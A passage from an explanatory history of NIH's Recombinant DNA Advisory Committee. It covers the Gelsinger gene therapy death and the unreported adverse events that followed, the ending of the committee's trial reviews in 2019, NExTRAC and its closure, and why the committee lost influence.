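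The committee accepted the outline of the plan 12 to 0, with two abstentions. To keep some influence, it also voted that any three members, instead of a majority, should be able to call for a public discussion of a trial, and that investigators should report in writing how they had responded to its advice. A motion to ask the FDA for similar reports failed 7 to 3, with four abstentions.

NIH published the final rules on 31 October 1997. It had first prepared an environmental assessment, which it had failed to do for the ice-minus bacteria, and found that giving up its power to approve trials would have no significant effect on the environment. Investigators covered by the Guidelines now had to send their plans to NIH and the FDA at the same time, but NIH only registered them. The committee could discuss a novel trial in public and make recommendations, but an investigator with the FDA's permission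 could reject them. Investigators still had to tell NIH promptly when a trial harmed a patient, though many were later found not to have done so.

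## What did the death of Jesse Gelsinger show about reporting to the committee?

Once the committee could no longer stop a gene therapy trial, it depended on investigators to tell NIH when something went wrong. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. NIH then asked other investigators for their safety data and learned of hundreds of deaths and serious illnesses that nobody had reported to it.

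### The trial at Pennsylvania

Jesse Gelsinger had a partial deficiency of ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC), an enzyme that helps the liver dispose of ammonia. About half of the babies with the severe form die within a month. Gelsinger controlled his milder disease with diet and drugs, although he had fallen into a coma in December 1998. The trial he joined tested whether a disabled adenovirus, from a family of viruses that cause respiratory infections, could safely carry a working OTC gene into the liver. The investigators did not expect it to help him. They gave the virus to 18 volunteers at six increasing dose levels.

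The RAC had approved the trial in December 1995 by 12 votes to one, with four abstentions, according to Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case*. Some members questioned giving a risky treatment to adults with mild disease, but the investigators preferred adults because they could consent for themselves. Members also worried about infusing large amounts of virus directly into the liver's blood supply, and the investigators agreed to use an ordinary vein. When the FDA approved the trial in 1997, it asked them to use the liver artery after all, hoping that less virus would travel elsewhere. Nobody told the committee about this change, and Mark Batshaw, one of the investigators, apologised for the omission in December 1999, according to NIH's *Minutes of Symposium and Meeting* (1999).

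The first volunteer received the virus around the spring of 1997, months before the RAC lost its power to approve trials. So even while it had that power, investigators could drop one of its conditions without its knowledge.

Gelsinger received the highest dose on 13 September 1999 and died four days later of a severe immune reaction to the virus. NIH's later analysis suggested that the dose had overwhelmed the liver and spread to other organs. The committee had preferred infusion into an ordinary vein, but this would also have carried the virus around the body, so it might not have saved him.

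James Wilson, who led the university's gene therapy institute and sponsored the trial, was a founder of Genovo, a company with the rights to market his discoveries. Genovo gave the institute more than $4 million a year. Wilson and his family owned 30 percent of the company, and the university owned 3.2 percent. A university committee reviewed the arrangement in 1995 and let Wilson keep his shares, but without voting rights. The consent form mentioned these financial interests in one sentence but gave no amounts. When another company agreed to buy Genovo in August 2000, Wilson's share was worth about $13.5 million in stock, which later fell sharply. He denied that money had affected any clinical decision.

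The investigators reported Gelsinger's death promptly, but they had not promptly told the FDA about earlier warnings. Steinbrook describes liver damage in previous volunteers that should have paused the trial, and the deaths of monkeys given much higher doses of adenovirus. The FDA had full legal authority over the trial but still did not get this information in time.

The federal government could still punish the investigators afterwards. In January 2000 the FDA shut down all the institute's clinical trials. In 2005 the university and Batshaw's hospital each paid just over $500,000 to settle federal claims that they had made false statements to NIH, the FDA and others. Wilson agreed not to sponsor any trial regulated by the FDA until 2010. None of them admitted the government's allegations.

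### The missing reports

In October 1999 NIH wrote to about 70 investigators who were using the same or a similar method of gene delivery, and many late reports followed. At a hearing on 2 February 2000, Senator Bill Frist said that NIH had received reports of 652 serious adverse events that nobody had reported to it before, and called this "really inexcusable" (U.S. Senate, *Gene Therapy*, 2000). Two days earlier, Representative Henry Waxman had asked NIH for copies of the 652 reports, according to a list of letters in his office's *Gene Therapy*.

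The other two figures come from press coverage. California Healthline's *GENE THERAPY* gives a total of 691 events, so NIH had properly received only 39, or fewer than 6 percent. Amy Patterson, the head of the NIH office that received the reports, admitted widespread under-reporting at the hearing but gave no count in her written testimony (Patterson (2000), in *Statement of Amy Patterson, M.D*). She said NIH had discovered the problem through its request about adenovirus trials. But Frist described a reminder to everyone doing gene therapy research, so the 691 events may include some from trials of other vectors.

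The figure of 691 counts serious adverse events, not people harmed by gene therapy. A serious adverse event was any death, life-threatening event, hospital stay, lasting disability or birth defect during a trial, whatever the cause. Many of the patients had advanced cancer. Patterson said that most of the events came from the patients' underlying disease, from other drugs such as chemotherapy, or from known effects of the vectors such as fever.

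Waxman's staff made roughly this mistake with a lung cancer trial when they suggested that gene therapy had killed 38 of 48 patients. A scientist from the National Cancer Institute later told the RAC that most of the 38 had died as their cancer progressed, and a further review attributed none of the deaths to the treatment.

But some of the late reports were worrying. One research centre had suspended a trial in June 1999 after three of its first six patients died, and NIH did not find out until after Gelsinger's death. Those patients were also terminally ill, and an investigator who saw only a few of them could easily have attributed each death to the cancer. Someone comparing many trials of the same vector might notice a pattern, which was a large part of the reason for reporting to NIH. After Gelsinger died, a RAC working group compared more than 70 adenovirus trials with over 1,200 participants.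 It recommended that such trials continue with greater caution.

### Two sets of rules

Investigators and companies had to follow different rules for the two agencies. The table shows those rules as they stood in 1999, drawn mainly from Patterson's testimony, the RAC's minutes and an NIH advisory report, *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000).

| | NIH | FDA |
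|---|---|---|
| Which trials | Those at or sponsored by institutions with NIH money for recombinant DNA research | All gene therapy trials |
| Who had to report | The investigator | The sponsor, meaning the company, university or person holding the FDA's permission |
| What needed a prompt report | Every serious adverse event, expected or not, and whatever its cause | Serious events that were unexpected and that the product might have caused |
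| Deadline | "Immediately" | Seven days for deaths and threats to life, 15 days for the rest |
| Could the public see it? | Yes, and the RAC discussed reports in open meetings | Generally not without the sponsor's consent |
| Power over the trial | None, though NIH could cut the institution's funding | Could stop it |

Suppose a patient with lung cancer dies two months into a trial, and the doctor is sure the cancer was the cause. The company running the trial can list the death in its next annual report to the FDA instead of reporting it urgently, but the doctor must tell NIH at once. A doctor who assumed that the company was handling safety reports, or that the FDA's rules were the only ones, would break NIH's rules without meaning to hide anything. Many of the 652 events probably went unreported in this way, since so many seem to have come from the patients' illnesses.

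Confusion is not a strong excuse, though, because NIH sent every investigator who registered a trial a letter reminding them to report all serious adverse events. According to California Healthline, the bioethicist LeRoy Walters told the senators that researchers had not reported adverse events because they did not take NIH's requirements seriously.

One way to tell confusion from concealment was to check which of the missing events the FDA already knew about. If a company had told the FDA about a death but nobody had told NIH, the company was probably not trying to hide the death from the government. In December 1999 the NIH director, Harold Varmus, told Frist that the agencies would compare their numbers (Pink Sheet's *NIH-FDA Gene Therapy Trial Adverse Event Reporting Study Under Way*). Patterson's testimony two months later included no results from the comparison.

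Patterson rejected the idea that the 1997 loss of approval power had contributed to the problem. She said the duty to report came from NIH's Guidelines and had not changed since the first trials. She was right about the duty, but investigators may still have taken it less seriously once the RAC could not block their next trial. The advisers behind the July 2000 report thought the change had signaled to researchers that the committee's recommendations were unimportant. Testing this would require knowing how many events went unreported before 1997, and neither Patterson nor the advisers gave that figure.

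### Reports marked "confidential"

Some companies and investigators did report events to NIH but tried to keep the reports from the public. In July and August 1999, NIH received several reports marked "confidential". The RAC responded at its meeting on 2 and 3 September, which ended six days before Gelsinger flew to Philadelphia for his treatment. It said that nobody should label any part of an adverse event report as confidential. It wanted to discuss the reports in public, with any trade secrets left out, so that local review boards and possible volunteers could learn from them.

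By November newspapers had found at least six deaths that nobody had reported to NIH, and one that an investigator had reported but asked officials to keep confidential, according to BioCentury's *Adverse publicity rattles gene therapy* (1999). Schering-Plough, a drug company, confirmed that three liver cancer patients treated the same way as Gelsinger had suffered serious side effects, but its spokesman gave few details, according to a news story republished by IATP, a farm policy institute.

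Marking a report "confidential" was a deliberate choice that ignorance of the rules cannot explain. But it was less serious than withholding the report, because NIH still learned of the event. Companies could also point out that earlier editions of the Guidelines let institutions mark parts of their submissions as trade secrets.

The companies' trade group, the Biotechnology Industry Organization, set out the case for secrecy in its 2001 comments on new reporting rules:

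- An unexpected side effect might point to a new use for a product, which a competitor could learn about before the company had patented it.
- The number of adverse events could show how many patients a company had enrolled and how fast it was moving.
- In a blinded trial, where nobody knows which patients are getting the real treatment, a publicised death could force a company to choose between spoiling the trial to reassure investors and watching its share price fall.
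- People could misread raw reports, as Waxman's staff had done.

The group also argued that publishing the reports would be a crime under the Trade Secrets Act. It cited a 1999 appeals court decision that protected the files of four abandoned drug trials, including adverse event reports.

The worry about misreading was reasonable, and the lung cancer case is a good example. The argument about competitors is less convincing. Karen Weiss of the FDA told the RAC in December 1999 that her agency already warned other companies about harm from related products, and that no sponsor had ever questioned this. If companies accepted that their rivals would hear about a dangerous side effect, it is hard to see why patients considering the same kind of trial should not hear about it too. The warnings may have contained less detail than a full report, but the RAC had offered to do without proprietary details.

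Public discussion also gave Gelsinger's father, Paul, information he had not received from the investigators. He had defended them for three months, but at the RAC's meeting in December 1999 he learned that the treatment had never been shown to work in people. He later sued.

Peter Lurie of the consumer group Public Citizen thought the real problem was that the FDA did not disclose the reports it received, and that the argument over NIH missed this (Lurie (2000), in *Letter in the Washington Post on Death of Jesse Gelsinger in Study*). FDA disclosure would have covered every trial, whoever paid for it. The FDA was drafting a rule to allow some disclosure, and the July 2000 report recommended reconsidering NIH's role if that rule took effect.

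### The repairs

The agencies acted quickly on the simplest problem, and from December 1999 the FDA told NIH every week about the adverse event reports it had received. But NIH had to keep this information confidential, and could publish the details only if it got them again from the investigator. NIH also told institutions to check their own compliance, and it planned site visits.

For their July 2000 report, the advisers considered giving the RAC back its power to approve novel trials. When pressed, the committee's members said they mainly wanted a guarantee that no patient would enter a novel trial before the committee had discussed it. The RAC met quarterly, but the FDA had to decide within 30 days, so some novel trials had started before the RAC's next meeting.

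The advisers unanimously recommended a way around this. A trial at an institution covered by the Guidelines already needed approval from its institutional biosafety committee, and NIH could forbid that committee to give final approval until the RAC had finished its review. NIH made the change in October 2000. The RAC still could not reject a trial, but it could now give its advice before the first patient enrolled. Only about a tenth of trials were novel enough for public discussion, so the change delayed relatively few.

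The advisers disagreed about how NIH should handle reports of adverse events. Some wanted NIH to stop collecting the reports and leave that to the FDA, while a few wanted it to publish every report immediately with patients' names removed. The majority wanted NIH to keep receiving reports, adopt the FDA's criteria and deadlines, and publish the data only after experts had interpreted it.

NIH broadly followed the majority. In December 2000 it proposed new rules, which took effect in stages up to January 2002. According to NIH (2002), the new edition of the Guidelines matched the reporting requirements to the FDA's and added sections on confidentiality and safety assessment. An investigator could also formally delegate reporting to someone else, such as the company. Under the proposal, safety reports would be public, and a new board would look for patterns across trials.

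This removed much of the confusion, partly by requiring fewer immediate reports. Under the proposed criteria, a death that the investigator blamed on cancer would be reported to NIH in an annual summary instead of immediately. Many of the 652 missing reports would therefore not have been late. Three of the advisers, Bob Roehr, Debra Lappin and Ruth Macklin, had warned against this. They wanted immediate reports of all serious events, whether or not anyone thought the treatment was to blame. They had a good point, because investigators could not always tell what had killed a very sick patient, especially with a new kind of treatment.

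In March 2004 NIH and the FDA launched GeMCRIS, a public database of gene therapy trials. Investigators and companies could also use it to report adverse events securely. Patterson had told the Senate to expect the first phase by the end of 2000. NIH later closed the database.

None of these changes gave NIH power over companies it did not fund. The 2002 Guidelines still had a section on voluntary compliance, and a decade later NIH's *About Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)* still said that many companies followed the rules voluntarily.

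In practice most companies came under the Guidelines through the hospitals that ran their trials, and the Biotechnology Industry Organization complained that companies felt they had to comply. The group had a reason to exaggerate, because it was arguing that NIH had become an unauthorised regulator, but NIH's advisers also said the Guidelines covered most gene therapy research. When a patient died in a trial the Guidelines didn't cover, the company had to tell the FDA but not NIH.

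## Why did NIH end the committee's reviews in 2019, and what replaced them?

After the Gelsinger case, the RAC kept discussing novel gene therapy trials in public but still could not block them. By 2013 NIH wanted to know whether these discussions were worth continuing, so it commissioned a study from the Institute of Medicine, the medical branch of the National Academies.

The study panel, chaired by the Georgetown University law professor Lawrence Gostin, reported in 2014. It found that the worst early fears had not come true. After hundreds of trials, gene therapy had not produced a contagious new germ or harmed society at large, as people had once feared. The Institute of Medicine also thought that the FDA, the local committees and the RAC had overlapping and "arguably redundant" roles. It concluded that the RAC should review a trial only if the other bodies could not do so adequately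 and at least one of these conditions applied:

- The vector, the genetic material or the delivery method was new to humans, so nobody knew the risk.
- The safety data came from a new kind of preclinical test, such as a new animal model, whose value nobody had confirmed.
- The treatment might have toxic effects that were not widely known, which would make it hard for other reviewers to judge.

The NIH director could also pick out trials that raised serious social or ethical concerns.

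The panel still wanted NIH to register every trial. To reduce paperwork, it suggested that the RAC use the file that investigators had already sent to the FDA. It also asked NIH to consider whether other new technologies, such as nanotechnology and synthetic biology, needed a public forum like the RAC, perhaps one that could look for patterns of harm across related trials.

### One trial in a hundred

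NIH adopted the three criteria in 2016. Under the new system, a hospital's institutional review board or biosafety committee decided whether a trial called for RAC review (Finch and Gostin, 2026, *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight*). NIH then assessed the trial against the criteria.

In June 2016 the committee publicly reviewed the first plan to treat patients with immune cells edited by CRISPR, a tool for changing DNA at a chosen point. Few other trials reached the committee. NIH later reported that only 1 percent of trials met the new criteria, compared with about 20 percent that had historically gone to public review. The 20 percent figure is rough, because the Institute of Medicine gave it as the rate for a single recent year, and the share was about 10 percent around 2000. But the fall after 2016 was steep by either figure.

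Much of this fall was intended, since the Institute of Medicine had wanted reviews to be uncommon. But the new system also relied on local committees to ask for help. A hospital new to gene therapy was the most likely to need the RAC's advice, but also to miss what was unusual about a trial. The 1 percent of trials selected for review may therefore be fewer than the number that would have benefited from public discussion.

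### The case for ending the reviews

On 17 August 2018 NIH proposed to end the reviews altogether. Its director, Francis Collins, and the FDA commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that there was no longer a compelling need for them (Mezher, 2018, *FDA, NIH Look to Streamline Oversight of Gene Therapies*). By then the FDA had approved three gene therapies, two for cancer and one for an inherited eye disease, and had more than 700 active applications for trials. MDedge quoted the two officials as expecting gene therapy to become "a mainstay of treatment for many diseases".

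NIH's main argument was that its oversight duplicated the FDA's. Investigators had to send trial plans, amendments, annual reports and reports of serious harm to both agencies, which no other kind of clinical research required. In *Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Research* (2018), NIH acknowledged that this arrangement had once been useful because the FDA regulated the trials while NIH provided openness. But it thought other systems now did some of what NIH had done. The public could look up trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a government website. The government had updated the rules protecting research subjects, and the FDA had drafted new guidance on making gene therapies and following patients over the long term.

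NIH also cited the Institute of Medicine's study, but its proposal went well beyond what the study recommended. The panel had wanted NIH to keep registering every trial and to keep the RAC for reviewing exceptional ones. NIH argued that the reviews should end because very few trials had qualified since 2016. That was a weak argument, because NIH had just adopted criteria designed to make reviews rare, and a rare review can still be worth having if the trial is the first of its kind.

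The duplication argument was stronger for routine paperwork. Once NIH had matched its reporting rules to the FDA's after 1999, there was little reason for a hospital to report the same event twice. But the FDA kept its reports confidential, so ending the NIH reports also ended the public's access to this information.

### The objections, and NIH's answers

NIH received 43 comments on the plan, fewer than on the 1996 attempt to abolish the committee. Few supported or opposed the whole plan, and only a minority wanted to keep the existing system unchanged, according to NIH (2019).

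One of the first objections came from Paul Gelsinger, Jesse's father, who called it a great mistake to give the FDA sole authority. In comments published by NIH (2018), he wrote that the FDA already had data that should have stopped his son's trial at a tenth of the dose Jesse received. He also wrote that the FDA had dropped a planned network for sharing safety data among gene therapy researchers, and that when the RAC asked why, the agency's representative replied, "my superiors answer to industry".

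Paul Gelsinger thought a second group of reviewers might have saved his son, though he accepted that nobody would ever know. The RAC had voted for the trial in 1995, so an initial review was not enough. His argument better supports continued reporting, which NIH now proposed to end, because the warning signs appeared in earlier volunteers after the RAC's vote.

James Trout, another commenter, wrote that many biosafety committees lacked the knowledge to assess gene therapy trials. The number of registered committees had grown by 59 percent in ten years, and most of them served places that reviewed such trials. Trout also wrote that staff in some hospitals handled gene therapy products much like chemotherapy, although some of the products contained viruses that could multiply. He thought the 2016 changes were too recent for anyone to have evaluated them. By 9 October 2018, a week before the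 comment period closed, he reported that the RAC's involvement had already stopped and that people were noticing its absence.

NIH replied that local committees (IBCs) had always reviewed every trial, whether or not the RAC did, and that they could bring in outside experts. It argued that claiming they could not manage without the RAC "undermines the authority of the IBC". But Trout's complaint was about whether the committees knew enough to judge a trial, and their authority to approve one does not settle that.

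Some hospitals get specialist help because the same experts serve on many committees. David Emery, a consultant who supported NIH's plan, had chaired biosafety committees for more than 300 institutions and run more than 500 of their meetings. An expert like that has probably seen far more gene therapy trials than a typical hospital scientist, but is unlikely to know each building and its staff well.

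Emery mainly criticized the loss of GeMCRIS, the public database of gene therapy trials. ClinicalTrials.gov did not require anyone to state that a trial involved gene therapy, or which vector and genes it used. Local committees relied on this information to assess risks, so he thought the website would be useless to them unless NIH added those fields. NIH answered that ClinicalTrials.gov provided "some useful data" and that other kinds of research had nothing as detailed as GeMCRIS. This fit its wish to treat gene therapy like other research, but it did not replace the information the committees had lost.

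Others objected to losing the RAC's public meetings. They doubted that the FDA, the review boards and ClinicalTrials.gov together could replace them, especially with gene editing just arriving in the clinic. NIH promised to keep the committee as a public forum under a new name, but it could discuss only trends in gene therapy, not individual trials. This ended the more useful part of the old meetings, in which members could question an investigator about a particular animal experiment or consent form.

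In *Sunset on the RAC*, Kahn and Mastroianni were more sympathetic to NIH. Both had served on the committee in the early 2000s, and Jeffrey Kahn had also sat on the Institute of Medicine panel. They thought it might be time to declare victory, since special oversight is supposed to end once a technology becomes familiar. But nobody had set out in advance how to tell when a technology had become familiar enough. They warned that without clear criteria for ending special reviews, people would be more reluctant to start them for the next technology.

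### What ended and what stayed

The changes took effect on 26 April 2019. NIH made only small concessions. For example, it had planned to end biosafety committees' oversight once the last patient had received the last dose, but Emery and others pointed out that some patients go on shedding the virus. The final rules let a committee continue its oversight after that point if it wished.

| | Before the changes | After April 2019 |
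|---|---|---|
| Registering a gene therapy trial with NIH | Required | Ended |
| Sending NIH amendments, annual reports and reports of harm to patients | Required | Ended, even for trials already registered |
| Public review of individual trials by the RAC | For trials that met the 2016 criteria | Ended |
| GeMCRIS database | NIH kept it up to date | NIH stopped updating it |
| Advice from the RAC on giving microbes new drug resistance, where that could spoil a treatment | Required before the NIH director decided | Ended, though the director still had to approve and to invite public comment |
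| Approval by the local biosafety committee | Required; its duties included reading consent forms | Still required, but only for biosafety |
| FDA permission and approval by the institutional review board | Required | Still required |
| Telling NIH about significant laboratory accidents and breaches of the Guidelines | Required | Still required |

NIH also exempted from biosafety review treatments given to a single patient under special FDA permission. Emery objected that the virus was just as hazardous to hospital staff when only one patient received it.

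Under the new reporting rules, a hospital had to tell NIH if a laboratory worker spilled an engineered virus and was clearly exposed to it, but not if a patient died after receiving the same virus in a trial.

### NExTRAC

NIH renamed the committee the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee, or NExTRAC, and let it consider any new technology in biomedicine. The charter, reproduced on NIH's *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)* page, provided for up to 25 voting members and about two meetings a year. NIH put the annual cost at roughly $440,000, including staff.

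NExTRAC was to advise on the areas NIH asked about. The RAC had been more independent, because from 1997 any three of its members could call for a public discussion of a trial.

NExTRAC first met in December 2019 and has published three reports. The first, in December 2020, proposed a way to choose which technologies deserved public debate. The second, in 2021, was about gene drives, which are genetic changes that spread through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance would allow. Scientists hope to use them against mosquitoes that carry malaria. This report led NIH to revise the Guidelines in 2024. The third report, in 2023, was about research that uses large amounts of personal data.

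The legal scholar Cargill criticised NExTRAC for never taking up xenotransplantation (transplanting animal organs into people), although its members had named it as a possible topic at their first meeting. Finch and Gostin replied that the committee had never expected to cover every technology that qualified. They agreed with Cargill that NExTRAC lacked the resources for the steady work its job required, and that local committees had lost a source of expert advice. Gostin supports a standing public forum even though he chaired the 2014 panel that recommended cutting back the RAC's reviews.

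In May 2025 NExTRAC's members learned that the government was closing the committee as part of a wider efficiency drive. Its charter dated from June 2023 and lasted two years unless NIH renewed it. Yet in September 2025 the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, announced the committee's "re-establishment" in *Charter Amendments, Establishments, Reestablishments, Renewals, and Terminations* (2025) and called its work "in the public interest". The same notice announced a meeting for 29 September, which turned out to be the last. NIH had therefore probably revived the committee just to let it finish a report on involving the public in clinical research. According to a news story republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, Bhattacharya praised the report at the meeting, which left some members confused about why they were disbanding.

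NExTRAC was one of many committees closed. The health department ended 75 of its 273 scientific advisory committees in 2025, including 49 at NIH, according to a Public Citizen study reported in The Nation's Health. NExTRAC's closure is therefore little evidence of whether its work was useful. Bhattacharya told the members that public discussion would continue through "alternative avenues", but Finch and Gostin could not tell what those were.

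Some commenters in 2018 had foreseen this risk and wanted the committee's duties to stay in the Guidelines, because they thought a charter would protect those duties less. NIH replied that committees like this one normally had their duties in a charter. The Guidelines offered little protection either, since NIH deleted the RAC's duties from them despite these objections. But that deletion took eight months and required NIH to answer its critics in public, whereas a charter could simply expire.

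### The Guidelines in 2026

NIH is now replacing the Guidelines themselves. It announced a review of biosafety in September 2025 and held six regional listening sessions. On 19 August 2026 it published a draft policy in its *Request for Comment* (2026) and took comments until 19 October. The policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version, so the existing Guidelines remain in force in December 2026.

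The present Guidelines apply to recombinant and synthetic genetic material. The draft policy would also cover toxins, prions (misfolded proteins that can cause brain disease), and natural germs that cause human disease, but it would no longer cover engineered plants.

It would also bind more institutions. An institution with any NIH funding, not just money for recombinant DNA research, would have to apply the policy to all its biomedical laboratory research that involves such hazards, whoever paid for it. A company with one NIH grant for an unrelated project would have to follow the policy in its own genetic engineering work.

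The draft would loosen the rules for gene therapy. Biosafety committees currently must approve all trials that transfer recombinant or synthetic genetic material into people, according to a table of changes from NIH (2026). Under the draft, they would have to approve a trial only if the product could multiply, insert itself into the patient's DNA or be shed by the patient, or if giving it involved a riskier procedure such as spraying it into the air. A treatment using a short-lived piece of RNA, for example, would probably no longer need their approval.

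The draft would restore some openness, but at the local level. Biosafety committees have had to post their meeting minutes online since June 2025, and institutions would also have to publish their accident reports. A new national centre would collect confidential reports of near misses. NIH could not use these reports to punish anyone unless the incident had infected a worker or released something into the environment. These measures would help the public learn about laboratory accidents, but they would not bring back public discussion of gene therapy trials before they start.

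Companies without NIH money would still be free to ignore the policy. In the draft's single paragraph on voluntary compliance, NIH encourages them to follow the policy's principles. NIH also asked for ideas on how to encourage compliance by institutions it does not fund, which is much the same question Fredrickson put to industry 50 years earlier.

### A company's trial and a company's laboratory

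Suppose a company engineers a virus to carry a working gene into the liver and, in December 2026, pays a university hospital to test it in patients. The hospital has NIH grants for recombinant DNA research. The company first needs permission from the FDA, which examines the evidence in private. The hospital's institutional review board then decides whether the risks to patients are acceptable and whether the consent form is honest. Its biosafety committee checks how staff will handle the virus, what they will do after a spill, and whether patients might pass the virus to others. The hospital later posts the minutes of the biosafety committee's meeting.

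Nobody sends the plan to NIH, and no national panel discusses it in public, even if the virus is entirely new. If a patient dies unexpectedly and the virus may have caused the death, the company must tell the FDA. In 2001 the hospital would also have had to register the trial with NIH and, if the trial was novel, wait for the RAC's review before enrolling anyone.

Suppose the same company, which has never taken federal money, wants to put a new gene into a harmless strain of *E. coli* in its own laboratory and grow 1,000 litres of the bacteria. Under the Guidelines, nobody outside the company has to review the experiment. The company can set up a biosafety committee and register it with NIH, but it can also start work without telling anyone.

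Some laws would still apply to the company. If the bacteria made a medicine, the company would need the FDA's permission to test it in people, and it might have to notify the EPA before using the bacteria in a commercial product. If it worked with one of the dangerous germs or toxins on the government's "select agent" list, it would have to follow federal rules on possessing and using them, as every laboratory must. The town might also have its own ordinance. But if the strain is harmless, the town has no ordinance and the company is not yet making a product, only the company's own employees check the experiment beforehand.

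## What caused the committee's decline?

Historians and former officials disagree about why the committee lost its role. Some emphasize the money to be made from genetic engineering, while others point to growing evidence that the technology was safe. Two simpler explanations are that the committee's rules never bound companies and that agencies with legal powers took over its work. All four explanations could be partly true, but they imply different orders of events.

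The table sets the committee's main losses against three of the explanations. Commercial interest has no column because it was growing or strong throughout.

| What the committee lost | Did the Guidelines bind the people doing the work? | Was there good evidence of safety? | Had a statutory regulator taken over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight of most laboratory work with *E. coli* K-12 (1981) | Yes, at universities | Yes | No |
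| Review of factories (by 1984) | No | For K-12, but less for other organisms | Only for medicines |
| Review of field tests (from 1984) | Only at institutions with NIH money | Very little | Yes |
| Power over gene therapy trials (1997) | Mostly, through hospitals | Some, but new vectors kept arriving | Yes |
| Public discussion of those trials (2019) | Mostly, through hospitals | Yes for the public, less so for patients | Yes |

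No column has the same answer all the way down, so none of these three explanations can account for everything.

### Rules that did not bind companies

The largest single cut to the committee's oversight was in universities, which NIH had the power to punish. In July 1981 NIH exempted most work in university laboratories, while the committee went on reviewing companies' plans for large-scale production. If NIH's lack of power over companies had caused the decline, the committee should have lost its hold on companies first and kept its hold on universities. NIH had hardly needed its power over universities. McGarity and Bayer (1983), in *Federal Regulation of Emerging Genetic Technologies*, counted only one case in which it had withheld money for a breach.

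The explanation seems to fit the 1990s better, when companies were paying for more of the research. LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the committee and led its working group on gene therapy, gives the figures in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. In 1986 the federal government spent $6.8 billion on health research and industry spent $6.2 billion. By 1995 the government was spending $13.4 billion and industry $18.6 billion. A growing share of the work came from organisations with no grant to lose. But companies still tested gene therapies in hospitals that the Guidelines covered, so NIH could still have used the power it gave up in 1997.

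The EPA could suspend a company's field test and NIH could not, which was a good reason to give field tests to the EPA. But NIH's lack of legal power does not explain why anyone loosened the rules for laboratories.

### The money in genetic engineering

The historian Susan Wright has made the fullest case that interests, more than evidence, decided the outcome. *Molecular Politics* (Wright 1994) compares American and British policy from 1972 to 1982, using archives and interviews with executives, politicians, scientists and trade unionists. Wright's shorter essay, *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, attributes the outcome to "the exertion of social interests", not to the solving of technical problems. It lists the interests of governments, large corporations, genetic engineering firms, scientists and parts of the public.

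Wright argues that nobody knew enough about the hazards at any point in those ten years to choose a policy on scientific grounds alone, so something else must have influenced the choice. Wright also thinks that the scientists at Asilomar had already narrowed the debate by treating the hazards as a technical problem, which made it seem natural for biomedical researchers to stay in charge of solving it.

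The timing of the decline is consistent with a commercial explanation. McGarity and Bayer noticed that worry about the research faded just as scientists were showing that engineered bacteria could make valuable products. In 1980 the Supreme Court allowed patents on engineered organisms, and the Bayh-Dole Act made it easier for universities to own inventions that came from federal grants. Biologists with views on the Guidelines now had more chances to profit from looser ones. According to Walters, Fredrickson feared that research had moved too far towards business, at the expense of basic science.

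But many scientists had resisted controls before there was much money in the field. Hogness was arguing against legislation in January 1977, when few companies had started. Fredrickson thought the central theme of the controversy was scientists' belief that they had a right to regulate themselves. Self-regulation is also an interest, and Wright's list is broad enough to include it. But almost any decision would have served somebody on such a long list, so the broad version of the argument is hard to test.

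Field tests and gene therapy both count against the narrower explanation that commercial pressure brought the controls down. If that were right, controls should have fallen fastest where companies had most to gain. Field tests are the clearest counterexample, because companies were eager to sell engineered microbes to farmers, yet their tests went from voluntary review by NIH to compulsory permits from the EPA. Gene therapy also had commercial backers in the early 1990s, when the committee had more say over individual trials than at any other time.

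In February 1982, in the middle of an investment boom, the committee voted against making the Guidelines voluntary. This is another possible counterexample to Wright's account, but a weak one, because the rules that survived bound universities and so placed almost no burden on companies. McGarity and Bayer attribute the outcome to strong public comment in favour of mandatory controls.

Commercial pressure was clearest in 1996, when everyone from industry who wrote about whether the committee should keep approving trials wanted it to stop. But Varmus already wanted this for his own reasons.

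### The evidence of safety

If the evidence drove NIH's decisions, NIH would have relaxed the rules first for the organisms that scientists had studied most, kept them where little was known, and tightened them after bad news. This is roughly what happened in laboratory research. The well-studied K-12 strain of E. coli got the big exemption, while experiments with potent toxins and drug resistance still needed approval in 1984. NIH also tightened the rules for gene therapy after Jesse Gelsinger's death, barring hospitals from enrolling patients in novel trials until the committee had discussed them.

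Some scientists who had called for caution also changed their minds. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss had wanted strict controls, but his own research on the risks persuaded him otherwise, and he wrote to Fredrickson to say so in April 1977. Maxine Singer, who had helped raise the alarm in 1973, was complaining by early 1979 that the rules were not loosening fast enough. She thought the committee was starting to resemble a "ponderous" regulatory agency.

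One can reasonably object that the reassuring conclusion about K-12 reached newspapers and scientists lobbying Congress before most people could check the data behind it. In July 1977 Sherwood Gorbach, who had chaired a meeting of experts on K-12 at Falmouth, Massachusetts, wrote to Fredrickson about the risks. Ten days later the *New York Times* ran a piece headed "No Sci-Fi Nightmare after All". The meeting's papers did not appear in a journal until 1978.

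This is a good argument about why the bills failed but a weaker one about why NIH relaxed the Guidelines, because NIH did not do so until December 1978, after the papers had been published.

Wright's point about uncertainty is harder to answer, since most of the evidence concerned K-12, a single feeble strain of bacteria. NIH partly conceded this in 1981, when it agreed that the risk seemed smaller than before but said that data were still insufficient in some areas. People with a stake in the research had a large part in judging how cautious to be about those areas. Still, Wright's argument shows only that the evidence left room for several policies, not that the evidence was unimportant. A sharp relaxation of the rules for K-12 would have been sensible under most of those policies.

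The evidence explains much less of the committee's decline outside the laboratory. Hardly anyone had tested engineered microbes outdoors when the committee lost oversight of such tests. In 1997, NIH gave up its power over novel gene therapy trials, which were the trials doctors knew least about.

### Agencies with legal powers

The arrival of statutory regulators explains the committee's decline best in the case of field tests. The committee's role shrank as the EPA and the Department of Agriculture, which could both impose binding rules on companies, became active.

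The roles of the FDA and the committee overlapped for much longer in gene therapy. The FDA claimed authority over gene therapy products in 1984, but the committee's role grew for several years afterward, and it kept its vote on novel trials until 1997. Evidently, the presence of a rival with legal powers was not enough to end the committee's role. By the early 1990s, however, the FDA had built what Walters calls "formidable expertise" in the field, and complaints that the two bodies duplicated each other's work became more persuasive.

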